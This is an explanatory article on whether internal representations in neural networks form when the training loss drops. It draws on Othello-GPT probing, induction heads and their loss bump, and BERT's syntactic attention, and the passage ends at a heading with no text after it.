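# Do Learned Representations Form When the Training Loss Drops?

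## How the timing of a representation is compared with a loss curve

Neural networks that learn to predict sequences often encode more than the sequences. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves from a board game can record the positions of the pieces in its internal activity. Researchers call such a record a learned representation, and they want to know when in training it forms. The easiest training measurement to obtain is the loss, a measure of prediction error. In some runs the loss falls steadily, and in others it stays flat for thousands of steps and then drops. A sudden drop may mark the formation of a new representation. Researchers can test this by tracking the loss and some measure of the representation over the same training run and comparing when each one changes. Some choices about how to make this comparison can reverse the answer.

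### Training on moves alone

The usual example is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) on 20 million games of random legal play. The network, called Othello-GPT, received each game as a string of tokens, one per move, that named only the square played. It was not given the board, the disc colours or the rules. After each move, it assigned a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusted its weights to raise the probability of the move that followed.

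By the end of training, the network's top choice of move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

For one game of T tokens, *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) writes the loss as

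L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t),

so each token costs the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. The mean over many games is the aggregate loss, one number per training step, and a loss curve normally plots that number alone, though an average can hide abrupt changes on a few examples. Researchers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights at chosen steps, because any later measurement of the internal activity needs the network itself.

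Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero. If eight moves are legal and the player picks one at random, the best possible loss is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). With four legal moves it is ln 4, or about 1.39, so a loss of 2.08 would be perfect in the first position but poor in the second. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) corrects for this with a score that equals 1 at the best possible loss and 0 for uniform guessing over the whole set of moves; its network for ordinary Othello reaches 0.995. In general, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the next token given all the earlier ones. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) computes this entropy for artificial grammars.

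A loss plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes, and a loss drop is a fall that is steep compared with the training before and after it. Neither has an agreed numerical threshold. *Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) defines a plateau as a period of little or no improvement on test data, typically before a rapid transition. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives one reason why plateaus exist. Its networks predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, and solutions that use too few of those tokens are nearly stationary points, where the gradient used to update the weights almost vanishes. A network can still change internally while its loss is flat. On the tasks in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), networks on a plateau have often already learned part of the answer, and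 their internal vectors for most output positions have become nearly parallel since the start of training.

### Reading the hidden board

The board position is a world state, the situation that generates the sequence but is never given to the network directly. To find out whether the network encodes it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts, for example, whether square E6 is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the largest sum. The probe's accuracy on games it was not trained on is called the decodability of the variable it predicts.

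The probe is simple because, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a powerful enough probe could read the list of moves out of the activations and work out the board by itself. Its success would then be little evidence about the network. Li and colleagues' linear probes for black, white and empty had an error rate of 20.4% at best, compared with 1.7% for probes with one extra nonlinear layer. Nanda found a linear code by probing for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which is what Othello-GPT encodes, since it predicts moves for both players. The direction that stands for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so the two cases cancel out when a linear probe for black is trained on all moves together. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.994 on a thousand held-out games with probes for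 mine, theirs and empty.

Plotting a curve over training requires refitting the probe at every checkpoint, because the network may move the same information to other directions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes while a language model underwent further training on a coding reward. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent decline came from using an old probe on a changed network.

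### How much of a drop a state variable can account for

A state variable can lower the loss only through the information it adds about the next token. Let X be the next token, S the state variable, and Z everything that the network's predictions already draw on. A predictor that draws only on Z cannot bring its average loss below H(X | Z), the uncertainty about X that remains given Z. With S as well, the limit is H(X | Z, S). The gap between the limits is the conditional mutual information:

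I(X; S | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Z, S).

A network that already makes the best use of Z can reduce its loss by at most I(X; S | Z) by using S. Real networks seldom use Z that well. If the loss is ε above H(X | Z), it can fall by as much as I(X; S | Z) + ε, where the ε part comes from better use of Z. A drop larger than I(X; S | Z) is therefore a sign that something besides S improved.

Suppose a network tracks which squares are occupied but not the colours of the discs. At one position, this leaves ten equally likely moves, and the colours would rule out five of them. Learning the colours can then lower the loss there by ln 10 − ln 5, or 0.69 nats. If the colours matter this much at one position in twenty and not at all elsewhere, the average loss can fall by only 0.035 nats, which is easy to miss on a noisy curve.

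Z has to mean what the network can use, which is less than what it has received. Otherwise the bound would be zero for Othello, because the full list of moves determines the board, so the board adds no information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by replacing entropy with the lowest average loss that any predictor from a chosen family, such as the linear ones, can reach. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a network that has worked out the board has made information usable that the moves already contained. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) argues in the other direction. It removes linguistic structure from a representation and uses the rise in the language model's loss to estimate how much information the representation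 loses about a word.

The bound limits how much S can lower the loss, but it does not determine whether S forms. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied Othello squares whose contents don't affect which next moves are legal. Networks encode these squares too, though less well. One cause is that later positions attend to stored features, so errors in later predictions help to train them. Another is that the network applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also gets computed at others. When they split the training signal by source, the part from the immediate next move had no clear effect on such squares (a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74, on their scale of influence), but the part from shared weights did (2.93 to 9.91). The variable's contribution to lowering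 the aggregate loss is the sum of the gains at every token whose prediction uses it, however late in the game.

### Five possible relations

With a probe curve and a loss curve from the same run, the dates can relate in five ways.

- The representation rises with the drop. This is the expected pattern if the variable was the missing piece of information and the network uses it as soon as it is there.
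- The representation rises before the drop. The variable is decodable, but the later layers do not yet turn it into better predictions. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) looks for this case by training a probe for the correct answer at every checkpoint and asking whether it succeeds where the model still fails.
- The representation rises after the drop. A cheaper feature may have produced the drop, with the full state following later for a gain too small to see.
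- The representation rises with no visible drop. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Both the excess loss and the error of a probe for the probabilities of those states fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. He claims a correlation between the two and no more.
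- A drop occurs without the representation. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) the network must produce the most recent even number after each plus sign. The loss falls steeply over the first 2,000 steps or so while violations of the rule stay level until about step 7,500, because the network first learns how common each token is.

One run can show several of these at once, since it may have more than one drop and more than one state variable. A representation may also show up in a measurement other than the loss or a probe, such as the local learning coefficient, which measures the loss surface around the current weights. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) plots this coefficient beside the loss.

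### Putting a date on a curve

The onset of a quantity is the training step at which its main rise begins. Researchers have to state the rule they use to find it, such as the first checkpoint at which the curve has covered 10% of the distance to its final value. They can also date a representation by its steepest rise, which is the interval with the largest increase, or by its saturation, which might be set at 90% of the distance. Suppose probe accuracy has covered 10% of its rise at step 1,000, climbs fastest around step 3,000 and has covered 90% of its rise at step 9,000, while the loss drops between steps 2,500 and 3,500. The representation formed before the drop if it is dated by its onset, during the drop if dated by its steepest rise, and after the drop if dated by its saturation. A claim about order should at least compare the onset of the representation with the onset of the loss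 drop.

A fixed threshold on a demanding score tends to give late dates, and most of the learning can already have happened by then. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) dates an event by the first epoch (pass through the training data) at which a network gets at least 80% of its twelve-bit outputs entirely right, and aligns the runs on that epoch. Accuracy on single bits rises well before it. If errors on the twelve bits were independent, each bit would have to be 98.2% accurate for 80% of the outputs to be entirely right. In these runs the errors partly coincide, so a somewhat lower accuracy per bit is enough.

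The choice of time axis changes where a curve is steepest. The curve 1 − exp(−t/5,000) rises fastest at step 0 on an ordinary axis, but at step 5,000 on a logarithmic axis, which compresses later steps. Both curves in a comparison therefore need the same axis, and the slope has to be computed on the axis that the claim is about. A staircase-shaped loss curve may not plot time at all. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) shows loss plateaus at levels that theory predicts, but the horizontal axis is training-set size and each point is a separate training run, so the plateaus don't correspond to moments within a run.

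If a representation measure rises and the loss drops between the same two neighbouring checkpoints, their order is unknown. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses a checkpoint every 50 steps up to step 1,000 to catch the fast early fall in loss. Farrugia-Roberts measured at every step up to 1,000 and then about 100 times per tenfold increase in step number. Those later measurements are about 2.3% apart, which is 23 steps near step 1,000 and 23,000 steps near step one million. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* was limited partly by the checkpoints available in the public Pythia series, with 154 for each of two smaller models and 72 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

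Coarse spacing also makes agreement cheap. Divide a run into 20 intervals, and let 3 of them contain a steep rise in probe accuracy and 4 a steep drop in loss. If the two have nothing to do with each other and fall anywhere with equal probability, the chance that they never share an interval is the number of ways to place the 3 rises among the 16 intervals without a drop, divided by the number of ways to place them among all 20:

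C(16,3) / C(20,3) = 560 / 1140 ≈ 0.49.

At least one overlap therefore occurs by chance about 51% of the time. All three rises would land on drops in only 4 of 1,140 cases, or 0.35%, so a full match is much stronger evidence than a single overlap. With 200 intervals and events still one interval long, the chance of any overlap falls to about 6%. Chance overlap is more likely in real runs than these figures suggest, because most changes in a network happen early. If all the rises and drops fall within the first 10 of the 20 intervals, the chance of an overlap is 83%.

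### Why a probe curve needs a floor

A probe accuracy of 0.75 is evidence of a representation only if it exceeds the baseline, the accuracy a probe could reach without that representation. Li and colleagues took their baseline from an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Linear probes on that copy already had error rates of only 27 to 29%, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) also includes a randomly initialised network among its baselines.

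Garg (October 2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, set a stricter baseline. He gave classifiers a summary of the moves that records, for each square, whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how long ago. The summary leaves out the colour changes, which are the hard part of Othello, so it amounts to the board as it would stand if no disc ever flipped. It uses no activations from Othello-GPT. He then fitted new probes to the released network on a thousand random games.

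| What the probe predicts | Always giving the commonest answer | Floor from disc placement | Linear probe on Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.745 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.986 |

The linear probe for black, white and empty scores below what disc placement alone explains, even when the comparison is a purely linear classifier on the placement features, which reaches 0.76. The probe for mine, theirs and empty covers 92% of the distance between its floor, which is the score that placement alone explains, and a perfect score. That distance is exactly what the flips contribute. Garg trained his probes on fewer positions than the original studies did, so the probe scores are probably a little low. The floor would be higher if the summary of disc placement also guessed at flips by a rule of thumb.

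The part of the curve below the floor therefore does not show when the network began to represent the board state. If accuracy for mine, theirs and empty climbs from 0.46 to 0.80 during a loss drop, the network may only have stored where players put their discs. The relevant onset for the board state is the point where the curve passes 0.81.

A score below the floor does not prove that a representation is absent. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. It would score worse than a list of words but still contain information that the list lacks. They therefore give one probe the simple features and another the simple features plus the representation, and take the difference between their scores. On ELMo, an older language model, this raised the estimate of part-of-speech information in the top layer from 0.16 to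 0.20 bits. Othello-GPT is a clearer example. Its black-and-white score is below the floor, but it encodes nearly the whole board in another form. Anyone who tracked its training with only the black-and-white probe would have recorded that the loss fell without a representation forming.

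## Induction heads and the bump in the loss of small language models

The best-known match between an internal structure and a change in the loss involves induction heads, which help transformers predict repeated text. If B came after A earlier in the text, these heads predict B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers acquire them early in training, during the same short stretch in which the loss falls unusually fast.

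### How two attention heads complete a repeated pattern

A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. The positions whose keys match best get the most attention weight, and the head adds information from them to the current vector.

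Suppose a text mentions "the Dursleys" more than once, and the network receives the name as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". After the second "urs", the network can predict "leys" in three steps.

1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and copies "urs" into the vector there. That vector now contains both the token and the one before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any position whose previous token was "urs". The key at the first "leys" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
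3. The induction head copies the token it attends to. This raises the logit of "leys", the score from which the network computes that token's probability.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. Implementing it normally takes two layers, because a head computes each attention weight from the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector for "leys" contains no information about the token before it.

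### Two scores to follow through training

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on random text. They repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much of its attention each head gave to the token that induction would suggest comes next. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write this prefix-matching score for a string of s random tokens shown twice:

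PM = (1/(s−1)) Σ A(s+i, i+1), summed over i from 1 to s−1.

Here A(s+i, i+1) is the attention weight from the second copy of token i to the token that came after its first copy. A head that always puts all its attention on that token scores 1. In eight small public models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds that the top score in each model is between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a head that attends at random. An induction head must also pass a copying test, which checks that it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

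The other score measures how much the network gains from a longer text. Researchers call this gain in-context learning, since the network adapts to the text without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at two positions, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀,

where L₅₀ is the loss on the 50th token and L₅₀₀ the loss on the 500th. (They often subtract in the other order, which only flips the sign.) A score of 0.4 nats means that the network gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.49.

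### The bump across 34 models

Olsson and colleagues applied both scores to 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention layers, while others also had MLP layers, which process the vector at each position separately. A set of larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In models with two or more layers, the in-context learning score started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 in a narrow window and stayed there for the rest of training. The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve showed what the researchers call a bump, a short stretch in which the loss fell faster than just before or after. Everywhere else, the curve flattened steadily. The one-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and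 their in-context learning score stayed low.

The loss on single tokens changed as an induction rule would predict. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" where the name had appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

A single circuit can noticeably affect the aggregate loss because repetition is common. In the text that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens complete a pair that already occurred in the same context. An average gain of 0.3 nats on those tokens would lower the aggregate loss by about 0.1 nats.

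The timing links induction heads to the bump more strongly in small models than in large ones. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so a window of 2 billion tokens contains about 40 checkpoints. For the large models they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints in total, at step numbers that doubled each time. One fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so for most of these models the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains a single checkpoint, and the order of events within that window is unknown.

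The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also rose during the first 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the change in the small models. This can't fully explain the bump, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump. But some other development could produce both the induction heads and the gain. Olsson and colleagues suggest that networks may learn a general ability to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would allow many circuits besides induction.

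### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction would be easier to learn. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key of the previous token into the current one:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}.

The function σ turns the trainable number α into a weight between 0 and 1. The key at "leys" can now contain "urs" without an earlier head, so one layer is enough for induction. With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified ones. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) similarly reports that one layer of a related design learns induction faster than two standard layers.

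This is causal evidence, since the researchers changed one thing and the gain in in-context learning shifted too. But smeared keys help any computation that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the result doesn't show that induction in particular was responsible. Olsson and colleagues also tested smeared keys only in models with one and two layers.

The researchers tested the heads by ablation, setting a head's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model did. They fixed the attention patterns of later heads to those of the intact network, so the test measured only the removed head's direct effect. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Results for models with MLP layers are harder to interpret, because removing a head also disturbs the MLP layers that use its output. The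 researchers did not ablate heads in the large models. They graded their evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

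A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, published with the paper, tested how complete the description of the circuit is. In two-layer attention-only models, his group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that ablation would add. For the induction head, the simple rule recovered about 65% and allowing matches on two tokens recovered another 10%, so the rule still leaves out part of what that head does.

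### What sets the timing

An ablation shows what a network relies on at one checkpoint, but not why the circuit appeared when it did. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the timing with clamping, in which they fixed part of the network's activity at its ideal value from the first training step and let the rest learn.

They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of two labeled images followed by a new copy of one of them. The network had to give the matching label, which it could get only from the context because the labels were random in every sequence. The loss first plateaued at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, where the network gave each of the two labels in the sequence a probability of about one half. It then dropped to nearly zero as the induction heads formed.

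A toy model shows how a plateau and a drop can come from parts that would each learn smoothly. Suppose the output is a product abc of three trainable numbers, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The gradient for a has size

(1 − abc) · bc.

If all three numbers start at 0.01, this is about 0.0001, so the loss barely falls until all three have grown. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.99, nearly 10,000 times larger, and the loss falls exponentially from the start.

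Singh and colleagues found similar behavior in the induction circuit, which they divided into three parts: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label. The drop took about 200,000 iterations with nothing clamped, and about 75,000 when they supplied the whole output of the previous-token head. When they supplied everything except copying, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. The part that delayed the drop depended on the data. More image classes slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying. The loss can therefore drop abruptly even if no single part is learned abruptly.

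They also found that removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, even though that head alone reached about 98%. The other heads could compensate for its removal, so a small effect from ablating a head does not show that the head is useless.

In language models, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could predict the onset from the training set-up alone. They fitted straight segments to the prefix-matching curve and took the first bend as the onset. The number of weight updates before it was close to

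U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. According to the formula, doubling B brings the onset forward by 23% in updates but delays it by 55% in tokens, so two runs can swap order when the time axis changes. In a minimal artificial task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length, whereas longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed in Aoyama and colleagues' runs. They put this down to the larger number of tokens in each update. When they varied the amount of repetition separately, more repetition made the score rise more steeply but did not significantly shift the onset.

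Aoyama and colleagues also saw the prefix-matching score rise slightly earlier than the accuracy of the predicted continuations. Accuracy counts only the cases in which the correct token ranks first, and the average rank of that token improved along with the attention pattern. The delay therefore does not necessarily mean that the network had a working circuit and did not use it.

The jump also doesn't seem to need special training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which examples most strengthened an induction head and finds them spread evenly over training. The circuit kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the 100 steps around the jump. This fits with gradual growth that becomes visible late. An earlier version of Hoogland and colleagues' *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) instead uses the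 local learning coefficient to divide the same period into two stages, and the circuit forms across both.

The window that Olsson and colleagues reported is not the same for all language models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the induction circuit in models with about a billion active parameters reaches its final size at around 6 billion tokens on one dataset and at 20 to 23 billion on another. These figures mark the end of the circuit's growth, so they should be higher than figures for its onset.

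### Whether the heads cause the whole gain

"In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, in which the network solves a new problem after seeing several worked examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two meanings in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which pass on a compact code for the task shown in the examples. Many of these heads also score fairly high on induction, which had confounded earlier ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads and removed only induction heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than after removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 in models above 345 million parameters.

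The score that Olsson and colleagues chose therefore favours induction. One reason, according to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), is that the harm from removing induction heads grows with position in the text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads soon levels off. The importance of induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial sequences with repeated structure, two models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fall to chance without their induction heads.

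Induction heads could still be a necessary step toward few-shot learning. In the public Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads only around step 16,000. Several heads changed from induction heads into function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared.

Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a model with a billion parameters while leaving out of the loss every token that induction could predict. The usual phase change disappeared, and at step 5,000 the model's accuracy at repeating random strings was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the effect came from which tokens they left out.

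The model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Across 34 such tasks, it scored 19.5% and the normal model scored 20.6%. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%, and both models began to improve at similar times. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 using only tokens that copying could not predict, even the normal model showed no sudden jump.

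This is better evidence about development than removing heads from a finished network, because the intervention acted while the abilities were forming. But the main comparison uses one random seed, and the altered model still developed some weak induction heads. The comparison therefore shows that few-shot learning can develop without the abrupt change, but not whether it can develop without any induction. The result is clearer for the loss curve, where the bump mostly reflects the copying of repeated text.

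### From an attention pattern to a world state

It is easy to tell when induction heads form because researchers know in advance what the attention pattern should look like. They can read the attention weights directly from any checkpoint without refitting a probe, and they can test on random strings so that ordinary word statistics don't help the model. Heads that score high on prefix matching can still have different functions. In Olsson and colleagues' largest model, one head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning, and find that the meaning-based heads are responsible for translating words.

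A world state such as the Othello board has no such known pattern, so researchers still need a fitted probe and a floor to compare it with to tell when the representation forms. Induction also requires only a record of which token followed which, not a model of the situation behind the text. It would be useless in Othello because players never use the same square twice in a game, so no move has an earlier match.

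The precedent shows that a circuit can visibly change the aggregate loss when it helps on roughly a third of all tokens. Şahin and colleagues' method might also work for state variables, including those that matter on far fewer tokens. Where researchers can calculate which tokens a state variable helps predict, they could leave those tokens out of the loss and see whether the drop disappears and whether the representation still forms.

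## Attention to syntactic neighbours in BERT and the loss drop around it

Like an Othello board, the grammar of a sentence is hidden from the model. It shapes which words appear, but a language model receives only the words. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, is a masked language model, trained to predict the 15% of tokens that are hidden from it, using the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues retrained BERT from scratch and found that its attention heads begin to follow grammatical relations just as the loss drops steeply. They then trained more copies while discouraging the heads from doing so.

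### Reading a parse from attention weights

A dependency parse links each word to the word it modifies, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Trained BERT models contain attention heads that specialise in single relations. One head may attend between adjectives and their nouns, and another between verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

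They measured it without training a classifier. For each head, the guess for the parent of word i is the word with the strongest attention link to i in either direction:

parent(i) = argmax_j max(α_ij, α_ji),

where α_ij is the attention weight from word i to word j. For each grammatical relation, they picked the head whose guesses were most often right. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent the head for that relation guesses correctly, here on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. The procedure uses the known relation to choose the head, so a UAS of 0.4 does not mean that attention alone could parse new text with 40% accuracy.

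The score should also be compared with a baseline. In English, a head that always attends to the next word finds the parent of many adjectives without tracking grammar. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls a head syntactic only if it attends to grammatically related words significantly more than a random baseline does. UAS subtracts no baseline, so part of a rise in it could come from heads that learn to attend to fixed positions.

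### Testing grammar and dating the changes

To test grammatical ability, Chen and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A masked model gives no direct probability for a whole sentence, so they hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities:

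PLL(x) = Σ log P(x_i | all other tokens in x).

The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher sum. Random choices would score 50%.

They dated the onset of a change by the point at which a curve f bends upward most sharply:

break(f, Δ) = argmax_t { [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] }.

Suppose UAS is 0.10 at step 15,000, 0.12 at 20,000, 0.35 at 25,000 and 0.37 at 30,000. With Δ = 5,000, the expression equals 0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21 at step 20,000 and 0.02 − 0.23 = −0.21 at step 25,000, so the onset is step 20,000. The rule gives an onset for any curve, however smooth, so an onset alone is not evidence of an abrupt change.

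### Events between steps 20,000 and 30,000

In all three of Chen and colleagues' baseline runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS, the measure of attention structure, began to spike at the start of this drop (the "structure onset"), then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Accuracy on BLiMP, the measure of grammatical ability, bent upward during the later part of the drop (the "capabilities onset").

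The delay between structure and ability depends partly on the test. When the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, most scores already jumped at the structure onset. On BLiMP, accuracy fell on some tests at the structure onset, but it improved clearly on most tests at the capabilities onset.

The researchers also checked whether their choice of measurements had created the jumps. They replaced UAS with the average attention weight on syntactic neighbours, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct answer, and both curves still rose abruptly. The original curves also rose abruptly when plotted against the size of the weights or the distance the weights had travelled, instead of the step number. The learning rate had finished its initial rise at step 10,000, well before the drop.

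The intrinsic dimension of BERT's vectors, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, declined during most of training but rose between the structure onset and the capabilities onset. Chen and colleagues interpret this rise as a short phase in which the network takes in information quickly.

Five of the MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 independently trained versions of BERT, come with intermediate checkpoints, but these are too far apart to confirm which change came first. By step 20,000, UAS had already levelled off in these models, and BLiMP accuracy seemed to have risen too. This is compatible with the same sequence happening slightly faster.

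### Training with the structure suppressed or promoted

To intervene, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j).

L_MLM is the ordinary prediction loss, and the sum runs over all pairs of words that a dependency parser links. For each pair, γ is the sum of two attention weights, the largest that any head gives in each direction. A positive λ penalizes attention to syntactic neighbours, and a negative λ rewards it.

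The researchers applied the penalty or the reward throughout training, or applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three runs per setting.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
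| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing attention to syntactic neighbours throughout training lowered grammatical ability and removed any clear capabilities onset. The suppressed models still scored above chance, so they handled part of the grammar in some other way. The BLiMP averages have standard errors of up to 0.05, but the suppressed models' deficit at 100,000 steps is statistically significant on the paper's test.

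The table also shows that the aggregate loss tracks grammatical accuracy only loosely. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had almost the same loss as ordinary models after 100,000 steps (1.76 and 1.77), but their BLiMP accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary models. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, the suppressed models' loss fell by 0.26 nats, but their BLiMP accuracy did not improve. Promoting the structure, by contrast, improved the loss early in training and made it much worse later, while grammatical accuracy stayed as high as in ordinary training.

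### The alternative strategy

The suppressed models' loss curve also bent sharply, but at about step 6,000, much earlier than the ordinary drop. For a while, these models had a lower loss than the ordinary ones. A network can therefore go through a loss drop without forming the syntactic structure. Chen and colleagues infer that suppression lets the network learn a competing strategy sooner, and they call the bend the alternative strategy onset.

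To identify the strategy, they took segments of n + 1 tokens from the validation texts, hid one token and measured how well the model predicted it from the other n. Around step 6,000, the suppressed models started to improve on the longer segments. Their attention also depended less on how far away a word was. The researchers conclude that these models rely more on the meaning of words across a long stretch of text and less on local grammar. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because better predictions from longer segments don't show which information the models used.

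The two strategies interact if the penalty ends partway through training. Removing it after 3,000 steps made the structure onset come earlier and the spike in UAS larger. Removing it at around step 6,000, in the middle of the alternative change, produced the worst models on loss, GLUE and BLiMP. Removing it later did less damage, but UAS never spiked. The researchers suggest that the network cannot go through the alternative change first and the structure onset afterwards.

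Brief suppression lowered the loss by only 0.02 nats at 100,000 steps, and by 300,000 steps the difference was no longer significant. The researchers picked the 3,000-step setting because it had the best test loss at 100,000 steps, so the early advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

### What the interventions add to the timing

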